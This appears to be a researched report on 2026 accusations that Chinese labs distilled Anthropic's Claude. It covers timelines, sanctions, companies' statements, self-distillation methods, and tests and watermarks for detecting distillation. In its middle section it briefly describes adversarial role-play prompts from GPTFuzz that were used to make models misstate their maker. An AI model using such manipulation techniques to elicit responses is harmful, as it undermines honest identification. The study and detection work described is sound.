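On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The administration said Moonshot had used Fable's outputs to develop Kimi K3. Researchers quickly objected that the administration had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The lack of evidence is a better defense than the innovations, since a lab can design a new architecture and still train it on a rival's answers.

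Hu objected that Moonshot had only 15 days to collect the data, train on it and test the model between Fable 5's public opening on 1 July and K3's release.

However, Fable 5's release on 1 July was a return after a withdrawal. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the model's restriction to two days after Anthropic's letter of 10 June. Bartak (2026), in *Kimi K3 vs Fable 5*, complained that the model had been gone for 19 days, which fits a withdrawal on 12 June and a return on 1 July. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) noted that the US government had forced the withdrawal about a month before K3's launch. Moonshot could therefore have collected Fable's answers before 12 June as well.

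Even the 15 days in July would have been enough for a modest amount of distillation. Anthropic's count of 23 million Moonshot exchanges over May, June and July averages 250,000 a day. At that pace, Moonshot could have collected about 3.8 million exchanges in 15 days, or 7.5 billion tokens at 2,000 each, and training on so little text is quick. Moonshot would also have needed time for testing, so the real figure would be smaller. The dates make it much less plausible that K3 owes most of its strength to Fable 5. Moonshot must have done most of the pre-training for its 2.8-trillion-parameter model well before July, and a few billion tokens at the end could only have refined it.

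Anthropic's September report does little to support Kratsios. It describes Moonshot's campaign as targeting Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models than Fable, and its section on Moonshot mentions neither Fable nor K3. Anthropic wrote in the introduction that only one of the distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos model (Mythos is a related, more restricted line), and the only such attempt the report describes is Z.ai's. The report doesn't rule out his claim, though, because Anthropic said that it was publishing only examples and that most, not all, of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded had gone to Opus.

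The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless repeated the charge as fact that month, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. They did not give a volume or explain the basis for the claim. They may have secret intelligence or information from another supplier, but the public evidence that Moonshot collected answers from Opus is much stronger than the public evidence that it trained K3 on Fable 5.

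### Replies to the charges

The accused companies said little at first. DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. None of the three labs that Anthropic accused in February had replied when TechInformed published its report. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June letter, and on 25 June the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times was still waiting for a comment. This early silence does not show whether the accusations are true, since a company facing sanctions has legal reasons to choose its words carefully.

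In Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's industry research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" now that American companies had climbed it. He added that distillation is a common way of compressing models across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common. It has written that leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, and that it objects to distillation done covertly, without permission and with false accounts. Tian did not address the accounts in the quoted remarks, and he was hardly neutral, since Anthropic also named SenseTime less than three months later.

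野生编辑部 (2026), writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu, makes a more careful criticism. *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* argues that Anthropic uses the phrase "distillation attack" for three separate things: breaking a supplier's terms, creating accounts by fraud, and forwarding users' requests without telling them. By this account, Anthropic wants American law to prohibit training on a model's outputs, not just to win a commercial dispute. The essay also criticizes the founders of China's AI companies, whom its title calls politically stupid, for failing to see how an American rival could turn a breach of contract into a question of national security. It considers ByteDance an exception because of the company's experience with TikTok.

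The American charges and ByteDance's rule cover different conduct. Most of what Anthropic describes would be objectionable even if the labs had never trained on its models' answers. Zhang's rule, as Luo describes it, prohibits the training itself, even when nobody has broken a contract or lied about an account.

### Sanction threats and what followed

Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune in June that existing US export controls did not cover distillation, which made it harder for Washington to punish. Those controls were written for goods such as chips, and a Chinese lab can collect Claude's answers over the internet without importing anything.

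The government could still punish the companies by adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that American exporters may supply only with a licence. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported on 17 June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than a hundred other companies, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

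In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions and be added to the Entity List. Stan links the threat to Anthropic's accusations. Financial sanctions can go further than export controls because they can stop American banks and businesses from dealing with a company at all. Either measure would be serious for ByteDance, which buys Nvidia chips and still has commercial interests in America.

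*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) predicted in early July that the United States would fail to stop distillation. The September charges somewhat support this prediction. Anthropic exposed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, but according to Anthropic, all three were still collecting Claude's answers or helping others reach the model in the following months. When Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

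The agencies therefore advised American AI companies to watch for unusual traffic, share information about suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers those users receive. Anthropic has since made Claude summarize its reasoning before showing it, and it may ask suspicious customers to prove their identity. These measures make closed American models harder to distill, whether or not the government imposes sanctions. Zhu predicted in December that outsiders would get less and less from a rival's reasoning traces, and the measures make that happen sooner.

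In November the Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese access to chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule restricting sales of American AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under a US arms embargo and requiring licences for five more countries. On 24 November the department announced seven additions to the Entity List. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. The other six were companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that American officials suspected of passing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China.

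The Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary to the Entity List five months after Anthropic's letter, but its stated reason concerned advanced chips, not distillation. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule, which cites a "significant risk" that the companies would divert the chips to unauthorized users but does not mention a proven diversion. Listed companies need a licence for every item that American export regulations cover, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

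By late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* was reporting that the US government and American AI companies were both restricting methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. ByteDance's rule protects it from only some of these restrictions. Seed loses nothing it was using if American labs make their models' answers harder to collect, but the limits on chips apply however a company trains its models, and a lab that has given up distillation depends on chips even more. 野生编辑部 similarly warns that opponents will always find something to attack in a company with customers or investors abroad, whether or not it distills.

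### The companies that nobody named

On 7 August Stan called ByteDance, in a headline, "the one Chinese lab Anthropic did not accuse". The text beneath more carefully says the one *major* lab. Both versions are wrong, because Anthropic did not name Tencent or Baidu in its February post, June letter or September report, and neither did the security agencies. Both are among China's largest internet companies and develop language models. The post and letter name only four labs between them, and the report brings the total to seven.

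A company's absence is some evidence that it didn't distill Claude, and its strength depends on how good Anthropic is at catching distillers. Suppose that before the accusations an observer thought there was a probability $p$ that ByteDance had distilled Claude, and that Anthropic detects and names a distiller with probability $d$. If Anthropic makes no false accusations, the probability after ByteDance's name fails to appear is

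$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If we start with a 50% chance that ByteDance distilled Anthropic's models, the fact that Anthropic hasn't named it lowers that chance to about 17% if Anthropic names 80% of distillers, but only to 41% if it names 30%. The higher rate seems more realistic for a large campaign, because Anthropic noticed Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges. A small team, or one that bought transcripts from a vendor, would be more likely to escape notice, although SenseTime did not.

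The agencies' list covers models from four American developers and goes back to late 2024, before Seed's first reported debate. Most of the conduct on both lists took place before Zhang addressed the staff in July. ByteDance's absence therefore fits the accounts that management had already rejected distillation more than once, but it doesn't confirm them. Tencent and Baidu are also absent, so a company could stay off the lists without a speech like Zhang's.

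The lists are much less informative about open-weight models, which Zhang's rule also covers. If Seed had distilled Kimi K3 on its own servers, for example, Anthropic's logs would not have shown it. The agencies do include one open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, among the models that Moonshot used. This suggests that Seed's researchers were too optimistic if they thought a lab could distill open-weight models without getting into trouble with the US government.

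## What other AI developers say and disclose about distillation

ByteDance is the only large AI developer known to forbid its researchers from training on any competitor's outputs, including those of open-weight models. Other Chinese developers have made narrower statements, usually in reply to an accusation, and some have made none. Several of them discuss distillation at length in their technical reports, but they describe distilling only their own models, which ByteDance also allows.

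### Public statements about rivals' models

Alibaba's position is the closest to ByteDance's. Hu wrote that in late June 2026, around the time Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public, the company told the press that it follows intellectual property rules and does not train its models on the outputs of proprietary AI models. "Proprietary" normally means closed, so Alibaba could distill DeepSeek's or Moonshot's open-weight models without contradicting that statement. Some of Seed's researchers asked for much the same rule in July, and according to Luo, Zhang refused.

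Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and its *Kimi K3* (2026) promised the full weights by 27 July. If LatePost is right that Zhang spoke on about 23 July, Seed probably could not yet run K3 on its own servers and would have had to collect the model's answers through Moonshot's service.

DeepSeek has issued one public denial, according to Hu, in correspondence with *Nature*'s peer reviewers about its R1 paper. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web text it had gathered might include some written by GPT-4. The denial covers only R1 and OpenAI's models, so it does not address whether DeepSeek later trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges.

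In July 2025, Huawei's research division denied that a version of its Pangu Pro model had copied elements of an Alibaba model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The division said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Incremental training means taking another maker's finished parameters and training them further. The statement therefore doesn't rule out distillation, since a lab could start a model from scratch, train it on answers from Alibaba's Qwen, and still truthfully say the same thing. Liang's remarks in August about in-house development didn't rule it out either. ByteDance's position is clearer only because Zhang and Zhu spoke about distillation itself.

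| Developer | Weights of its main language models | Public position on rivals' models | Relevant disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nearly all closed | Refuses to distill them, including open-weight models by Luo's account | Released a version of Seed-OSS-36B trained with synthetic data |
| Alibaba | Mixed | Does not train on proprietary models' outputs | May use content from Qwen Chat's users |
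| DeepSeek | Open | Denies that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning | Merged more than ten of its own specialist models into V4 |
| Moonshot | Open | No official response by mid-August 2026 | Merged nine of its own specialist models into K3 |
| Xiaomi | Open | No known policy | Merged its own specialist models into MiMo-V2-Flash |
| Huawei | Some open | Denies further training of other makers' models | Built Pangu Pro on its own chips |

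According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Alibaba tells Qwen Chat users that it may use "de-identified user content" to improve its models, but it does not disclose which other products contribute data. People sometimes paste one chatbot's answer into another, so a developer that trains on its users' conversations may also train on a rival's text. This would make a promise not to use proprietary outputs hard to keep perfectly, even for a company that meant it.

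According to Hu, MiniMax had not officially responded to Anthropic's accusations by mid-August. Neither Z.ai nor Tencent has a known public policy on distillation. This silence is weak evidence about their internal rules. ByteDance had also not publicly discussed the matter between 2023 and 5 August, even though by several accounts its management had already refused to distill.

A public policy also doesn't prove that a company follows it. Alibaba's statement is hard to reconcile with the amount of Claude traffic that Anthropic attributes to it, unless Alibaba used the answers for something other than training. Outsiders can't check ByteDance's promise any better than Alibaba's. But ByteDance's is slightly better evidence, because Zhang made it to the researchers who had to work under it and reporters learned of it from employees, whereas Alibaba made its statement to the press while facing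 criticism.

### How developers distill their own models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists from its base model and then merged them. DeepSeek trained separate copies of the base model for areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. It also trained specialists with different limits on reasoning length, because it offers users three levels of effort.

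Users need one model that does everything, though. According to DeepSeek, averaging the specialists' parameters often makes the result worse, and so does running reinforcement learning on all the areas together. It therefore merges them by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes the answers and the relevant specialist serves as its teacher. Training reduces

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

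The student is $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{E_i}$ is one of the $N$ specialists and $w_i$ is the weight that DeepSeek gives it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For one position in the text it equals

$$\sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

where $q_v$ is the student's probability for word $v$ and $p_v$ is the specialist's.

In the earlier sentence about the cat, the teacher's probabilities for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" were 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. If a half-trained student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.90. Nearly all of it comes from "moon", because the contributions of the other two words almost cancel out. Training therefore concentrates on a mistake the student would make one time in five. Stored text from the teacher would hardly ever contain "moon", so it would rarely show the student this mistake.

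The developer can save computation by comparing the two models' probabilities only for the word the student wrote. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is +0.56 for "mat", −0.93 for "sofa" and −4.52 for "moon". The average over the words the student might write is correct, at −0.90, but the standard deviation is about 1.9, so a single word gives a very noisy estimate. DeepSeek writes that this shortcut often makes training unstable, so it compares the models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using the shortcut to merge seven specialists, with only one teacher probability per token, although the software could have handled the full list.

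DeepSeek identifies the teachers as specialist models that it trained itself, so this stage is self-distillation. The method would not work with Claude as the teacher. To save memory, DeepSeek stores a teacher's last internal state and recomputes the full list of probabilities from it when needed. This requires the teacher's parameters, and Claude's are not public. DeepSeek could get parameters from a rival's open-weight model, but it would also have to reconcile two different vocabularies.

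Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot trained nine teachers in-house, one for each combination of three areas and three effort levels, and then distilled them into one model. Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, in *Kimi K3*, give the same sequence, preceded by a round of fine-tuning.

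The method has spread quickly. Xiaomi used it for the model in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and found that on mathematics and coding tests the merged model equaled or beat the best specialist model in most areas. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company that competes with ByteDance, merged five specialists, according to *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model made from twelve specialists.

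The word "distillation" in a technical report therefore doesn't show whether the developer copied a competitor. Xiaomi published its account of self-distillation in January, and in September Anthropic accused it of rerunning its users' conversations through Claude. Both can be true, because a lab can use different teachers at different stages.

DeepSeek's specialist models learn from worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek calls these examples high-quality and specific to each area, but its account of this stage doesn't say who or what wrote them. If some came from Claude, the merged model would retain part of what the specialists learned from them, and DeepSeek's description of the merger would still be accurate. DeepSeek also added records of agents' work partway through pre-training to improve coding, and it doesn't say where those records came from.

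DeepSeek says it filters mass-produced machine text out of the web pages it trains on to avoid "model collapse", the decline in quality that can follow when models train on too much model-written text. The filter would catch some stray chatbot answers, but it doesn't apply to text that DeepSeek collects on purpose. DeepSeek also reran tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for its report, so it evidently had some way to query Claude. But testing a competitor's model is not distillation, and ByteDance admitted to using GPT for evaluation in 2023.

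Moonshot's notes on images offer a small parallel to ByteDance's technical argument. To train the part of a model that reads images, developers often start with someone else's trained network. According to Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot trained this part of K3 from scratch because starting with Google's SigLIP network made training less stable, and K3 did no worse on vision tests as a result. So a lab may have practical reasons to stop building on other developers' models. But Moonshot reported comparing the two approaches, whereas Zhu gave no measurements for his claim about distilled text.

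### What researchers describe as common practice

Researchers interviewed by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in August 2026 described distillation as a cold start, which usually means a first round of training examples that makes a model good enough to improve by reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's procedure, this would be the fine-tuning stage whose examples have no stated author.

A cold start matters because reinforcement learning needs successes to work with. DeepSeek uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model attempts the same problem several times and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all of them are average and the model learns nothing. With a chance $p$ of solving the problem and $G$ attempts, the probability of at least one success is

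$$1-(1-p)^G$$

Suppose a lab allows 16 attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of producing a correct solution to learn from. If training on a rival's solutions raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%, and the model can then learn mostly from its own attempts. The lab could truthfully credit most of the model's ability to its own reinforcement learning, even if it had needed a competitor's solutions to get started.

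A lab can do a cold start without a competitor's model by hiring people to write the first examples or by using an earlier model of its own. The question is how much time and money that takes.

Zhang Chi, the former Seed researcher, described the choice in much the same way to Into Asia in April 2026, three months before Zhang Yiming's speech. A lab that wants a good explanation of a mathematics problem can pay an expert to write one. Or it can ask Gemini, Claude or GPT, which are usually right if the problem is not too hard, and copy the answer into its training data. Copying is cheaper and much faster, and he guessed that "a lot of companies in China go the easy way".

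He saw this as one reason that Chinese labs were falling further behind American ones, since people who copy answers can avoid the hard job of building their own data pipeline. Zhu made a similar argument in December. Zhang Chi had little reason to flatter the company, since he had by then left for Peking University and had spoken months before its policy became news.

At Seed he worked mainly on proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. He had little firsthand experience of other Chinese companies, so his guess about what they do rests partly on what friends told him and on Anthropic's accusations, which had come out two months earlier.

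Asked what advantages China had over America in AI, he also said that American labs had their own data pipelines, "but we sort of spent too much time on distillation". This is in some tension with ByteDance's account of itself. Given the question, "we" probably means Chinese labs in general, but he had just spent a year at Seed and did not exclude it. If he did mean Seed, either some researchers there distilled rivals' models despite management's refusals, or he was referring to distillation from Seed's own models.

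Zhang Chi said ByteDance's international divisions could use Claude through Cursor, a coding tool, and he expected future Chinese models to be built partly by such tools. This is another kind of dependence on American models, but Zhang Yiming's rule as reported would not forbid it, because a program that Claude writes to run a training job is not training data. Seed could therefore use Claude to build its models faster without distilling any model.

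### Whether distilling a competitor is legitimate

American researchers openly trained on other developers' outputs before the practice became a diplomatic issue. Hu gives three examples from 2023. Stanford made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Researchers at Berkeley trained Vicuna on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Microsoft trained Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. Hu writes that nobody called Stanford an attacker, though he accepts that scale and methods have changed since.

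These projects differ from the alleged Chinese campaigns in two ways relevant to the accusation. Their makers named the teacher models, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. But they are clear cases of American developers training on another company's outputs. In 2023, The Verge reported that a Google researcher had resigned over his colleagues' attempt to use ChatGPT conversations, which suggests that at least one large commercial lab had considered doing the same less openly.

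Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the broadest defense. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he said that learning from AI, like learning from other sources of knowledge, "is fundamental to intelligence". He thought companies should face consequences if they violated contracts or privacy, but he opposed shutting out Chinese models. Huang has a commercial interest in the matter. He told Axios that free AI would be great for chips, because cheaper models bring in more users and more users need more computing power.

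Three days after that interview, on 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Dell, made a more careful version of the argument in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They called distillation a widely used way to improve, evaluate and validate models, and said it belonged to a tradition of building on existing technology that open-source software had helped establish. They accepted that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models were a real problem, but wanted specific legal and commercial remedies rather than sweeping restrictions on distillation.

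Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. They had little to lose if others distilled such models, and they could benefit from cheap open ones. These incentives don't explain why everyone who joined later signed. By August, an updated version of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, and its passage on distillation was unchanged.

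OpenAI had complained to Congress about DeepSeek's distillation in February. Both OpenAI and companies that want to build on others' models could agree to the letter's wording, because it condemns unlawful extraction without specifying which methods are unlawful. A lab that breaks a supplier's terms of service has breached a contract, but whether it has also stolen anything is a separate legal question.

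Anthropic did not sign the letter, but within days it published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right answer to distillation, and said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. His objection was that distillation, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch, lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise permit and partly escape American export controls. He therefore wanted the government to deter industrial-scale distillation.

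Anthropic doesn't object to distillation itself, which it calls a "widely used and legitimate training method" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also noted that thousands of authors had accused Anthropic of training on books downloaded from pirate libraries, and that the company settled for $1.5 billion. This history makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that developers should never train on other people's work without permission, but its complaints about false identities and broken terms don't depend on that argument.

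Huang and the letter's signatories were telling Washington what to allow, and Amodei was telling it what to deter, so neither side's case settles whether ByteDance was right. Zhu objects that distillation leaves a lab with a poor understanding of its own models, which could be true even if every supplier gave permission. A researcher at Seed could therefore support Zhang's rule while accepting everything in the letter, and could object to fake accounts without supporting the rule.

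Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the leaders but cannot make them match or surpass American ones. Zhang reportedly told Seed much the same about copying Claude. Both had reasons to say so, since Amodei was arguing that chips decide who leads and Zhang was asking his staff to be patient. DeepSeek says V4 is about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning, which fits Amodei's estimate but does not show that distillation is the reason. Smaller Chinese labs had already overtaken Seed, so being a few months behind Claude would have been an improvement for it.

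## Tests for traces of other models in a model's outputs

A student model can pick up its teacher's habits along with its skills, including its phrasing, the order of its arguments and sometimes its name. Researchers have therefore tried to detect distillation from a model's answers alone, which any Doubao customer can collect. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that well-known models usually show high levels of distillation, "except for Claude, Doubao, and Gemini". But they tested only one early Doubao model, and neither of their measures distinguishes distillation very well from similarities that arise in other ways.

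### The 2025 study

One test checks whether models misidentify themselves. Lee and colleagues began with 50 prompts on topics such as who made the model and where its developers work. A program called GPTFuzz then wrapped the prompts in role-play and other tricks, kept the versions that worked and made new variants of them. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. Under the strict scoring rule, a reply counted only if the model wrongly traced itself to OpenAI, Anthropic, ChatGPT or Claude. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max did this in about 25% of attempts. Doubao-Pro-32k and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no suspicious replies.

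The other measure is similarity to GPT-4o. The researchers asked a dozen models questions from three collections. A judge model compared each answer with GPT-4o's in style, logical structure and content, and scored the similarity from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar).

| Model | Average similarity to GPT-4o | Similarity on math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 3.63 | 3.73 |
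| Doubao-Pro-32k | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 4.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | 4.31 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.05 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 4.13 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 4.34 |
| An older version of GPT-4o | 4.24 | 4.31 |

Doubao's average is low, but on math it scores the same as DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini matches the older GPT-4o. Correct solutions to a math problem tend to look alike regardless of which model the solver learned from, so the measure partly reflects agreement on the right answer. The published figures also contain a mistake somewhere. The paper prints identical results for the other two collections, and those results don't produce the averages in its main table.

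Models with a known teacher show how hard the scores are to interpret. DeepSeek has published small models that it trained on R1's answers. On math, their similarity to R1 was only 3.2 to 3.8, less than Doubao's similarity to GPT-4o. The two comparisons use different reference models, so they aren't strictly equivalent, but no obvious cutoff would flag DeepSeek's small models without also flagging Doubao. Lee and colleagues showed that the score rises when a small Qwen model trains on the evaluation data. On one collection, it rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. However, they tested the model on the questions it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that the measure would detect distillation from answers to other questions.

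The identity test has a different weakness, because a developer can teach a model its name. Lee and colleagues describe Phi-4 as a model designed for distillation from GPT, yet it mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer. They think its developers had carefully edited the data about its identity. The largest Qwen 2.5 model misidentified itself in 21% of attempts before post-training and in none afterwards. Doubao's clean result could therefore mean that it never trained on much GPT text, or that ByteDance taught it well to call itself Doubao. The model also predates most of Seed's debates about distillation, so its result can't show whether the company later kept its researchers from distilling rival models.

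### Later results for ByteDance's models

Later identity tests are less favorable to ByteDance. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 black-box models named the wrong developer. Seed made one that named OpenAI and one that named Anthropic, though these may be the same model. UI-TARS, another ByteDance model, named Alibaba Cloud. A model can pick up that answer if its developers start from Alibaba's published weights, which is borrowing but not distillation.

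ZenMux's *Data Explorer* has a larger sample, with 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. In about 8.2% of the answers, the model identified itself as another company's. For each company, ZenMux, which sells access to many developers' models, counts how often other companies' models identify as that company's and subtracts how often that company's own models identify as another's. Doubao's balance was −471, so its models misidentified themselves at least 471 times, or more than a tenth of all such mistakes. Only Tencent, LongCat and DeepSeek had worse balances. These are raw counts, so a company with several models in the test has more chances for mistakes.

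### How a model learns another's name from the web

In early June 2026 a Chinese commentator accused Anthropic of distilling Alibaba's Qwen, citing a screenshot in which Claude Opus 4.8 called itself Qwen when asked in Chinese. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* recounts that a user of the Chinese developer forum V2EX first suspected fake relay services, but then got the same reply through Anthropic's official API. Another user got the correct name by asking in English. The article attributes the wrong name to some mix of contaminated training data, sensitivity to the prompt and perhaps rerouted requests.

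Contamination here means chatbot answers that developers unintentionally collect along with other web pages. Much of the chatbot text on Chinese websites presumably comes from Chinese models. A model trained on enough of it may learn that "Qwen" often follows "I am" in a Chinese chatbot's answers. Post-training then has to teach the model its correct name, and this correction may work more reliably in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek made a similar point about unintentionally collected GPT-4 text when it defended R1.

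Claude Sonnet 4.6 also misidentifies itself. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that, when asked in Chinese, it answered "ChatGPT" to one prompt and "DeepSeek" to another, and that 36 of 102 models named a different model at least once. If a wrong name proved distillation, Anthropic would have distilled Qwen, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In *STEMMA* (2026), another adversarial identity test, most models that named the wrong maker chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A lab that wanted to copy a rival would probably choose one of those three, but people also quote their chatbots the most.

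### Tests based on sentence structure

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a test based on habits of grammar, which are harder to edit out than a model's name. It needs only responses to the same prompts from the suspected student and a list of candidate teachers.

SCOUT first replaces every word with its part of speech, so "the short answer is" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. It counts all sequences of three to five such labels, drops the patterns that the candidates use about equally often, and averages the rest into a profile for each candidate. For prompt $i$, it then measures the distance $\delta_i(S,T)$ between the student's answer and the profile of candidate $T$. A small distance may mean only that $T$ writes in a very ordinary way, so SCOUT compares it with the distances of the other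 candidates from $T$:

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)\big]}{\sigma(T)}$$

$N$ is the number of prompts, $\mu_i(T)$ is the other candidates' average distance from $T$ on prompt $i$, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of their distances. The candidate with the lowest $Z$ is the most likely teacher. SCOUT identifies it as the teacher only if the second-lowest $Z$ is sufficiently higher, and otherwise returns no result.

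In the main test, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 public models descended from two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Most of the 12 had undergone further reinforcement learning. In another test, it identified the correct teacher for 33 of 38 small, newly distilled students. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT never identified a wrong one as the teacher.

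Anyone could try this method on Doubao, but its impressive results came from small models that had learned heavily from a known teacher. Seed's researchers, by contrast, wanted to mix some rival outputs into a much larger training program. The method is also less reliable when the candidate teachers include closely related models. Jang and colleagues found that further training on written examples could make the earlier teacher impossible to identify.

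The test also provides little evidence about contamination. The two models that served as undistilled controls came out in 2024, before R1 existed, so their training data could not have included R1's answers from the web. A 2026 model's training data may include millions of them. An auditor of ByteDance would most need SCOUT to tell such a model from one deliberately trained on R1's answers, and these controls don't test whether it can.

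*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a small add-on to a language model for each of five model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. It attributes a text to the family whose add-on makes the text most probable. The method identified the teacher of every distilled model in the researchers' test. When the task was ordinary attribution, identifying which family wrote a text, accuracy fell from 99.7% on familiar material to 74.3% when both the subject matter and the model versions were new. An outsider studying Doubao would usually face both of those conditions.

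Leading chatbots can sometimes identify which lab's model wrote a text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked them to name the lab behind stories and articles by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight labs. The chatbots usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, and the researchers suggest distillation as a possible reason. K3's resemblance to Claude would fit Anthropic's claim that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but a chatbot that can recognize Claude's style well and K3's hardly at all may also just name the familiar lab whose style is most similar.

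Access to a model's internals helps a good deal. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares how probable a candidate teacher's text is under the suspected student and under an earlier version of that student. A teacher whose text has become unusually probable through training is the likely source. In Jang and colleagues' trial on math prompts, this method also identified R1 for all 12 descendants when it had the version from before distillation, but for only three when it had the version from just after. An outsider could try it on Seed-OSS-36B, whose weights are public in several versions, but only ByteDance has the earlier versions of Doubao's main models.

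### Watermarks that survive training

A supplier can also mark its text in advance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude often has several equally good next words and normally picks among them at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether a long text contains the expected choices. A student model trained on enough marked text picks up a faint version of the pattern.

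Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, have the strongest published test for such a pattern. They work at Meta and tried it on 1,200 small students. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The auditor collects answers from the suspected student. The teacher writes separate sets of answers under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it never used in public.
2. For each set, the auditor calculates how the parameters of a small, clean model would have to change to make that text more probable. These changes form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a direction.
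3. The auditor removes the part of each direction that clean models share, since it reflects the subject and format of the answers.
4. A score $S(k)$ measures how closely the student's remaining direction agrees with that of key $k$. The auditor then ranks the real key, $k^*$, among the $M$ decoys:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{j: S(k_j)\ge S(k^*)\}}{M+1}$$

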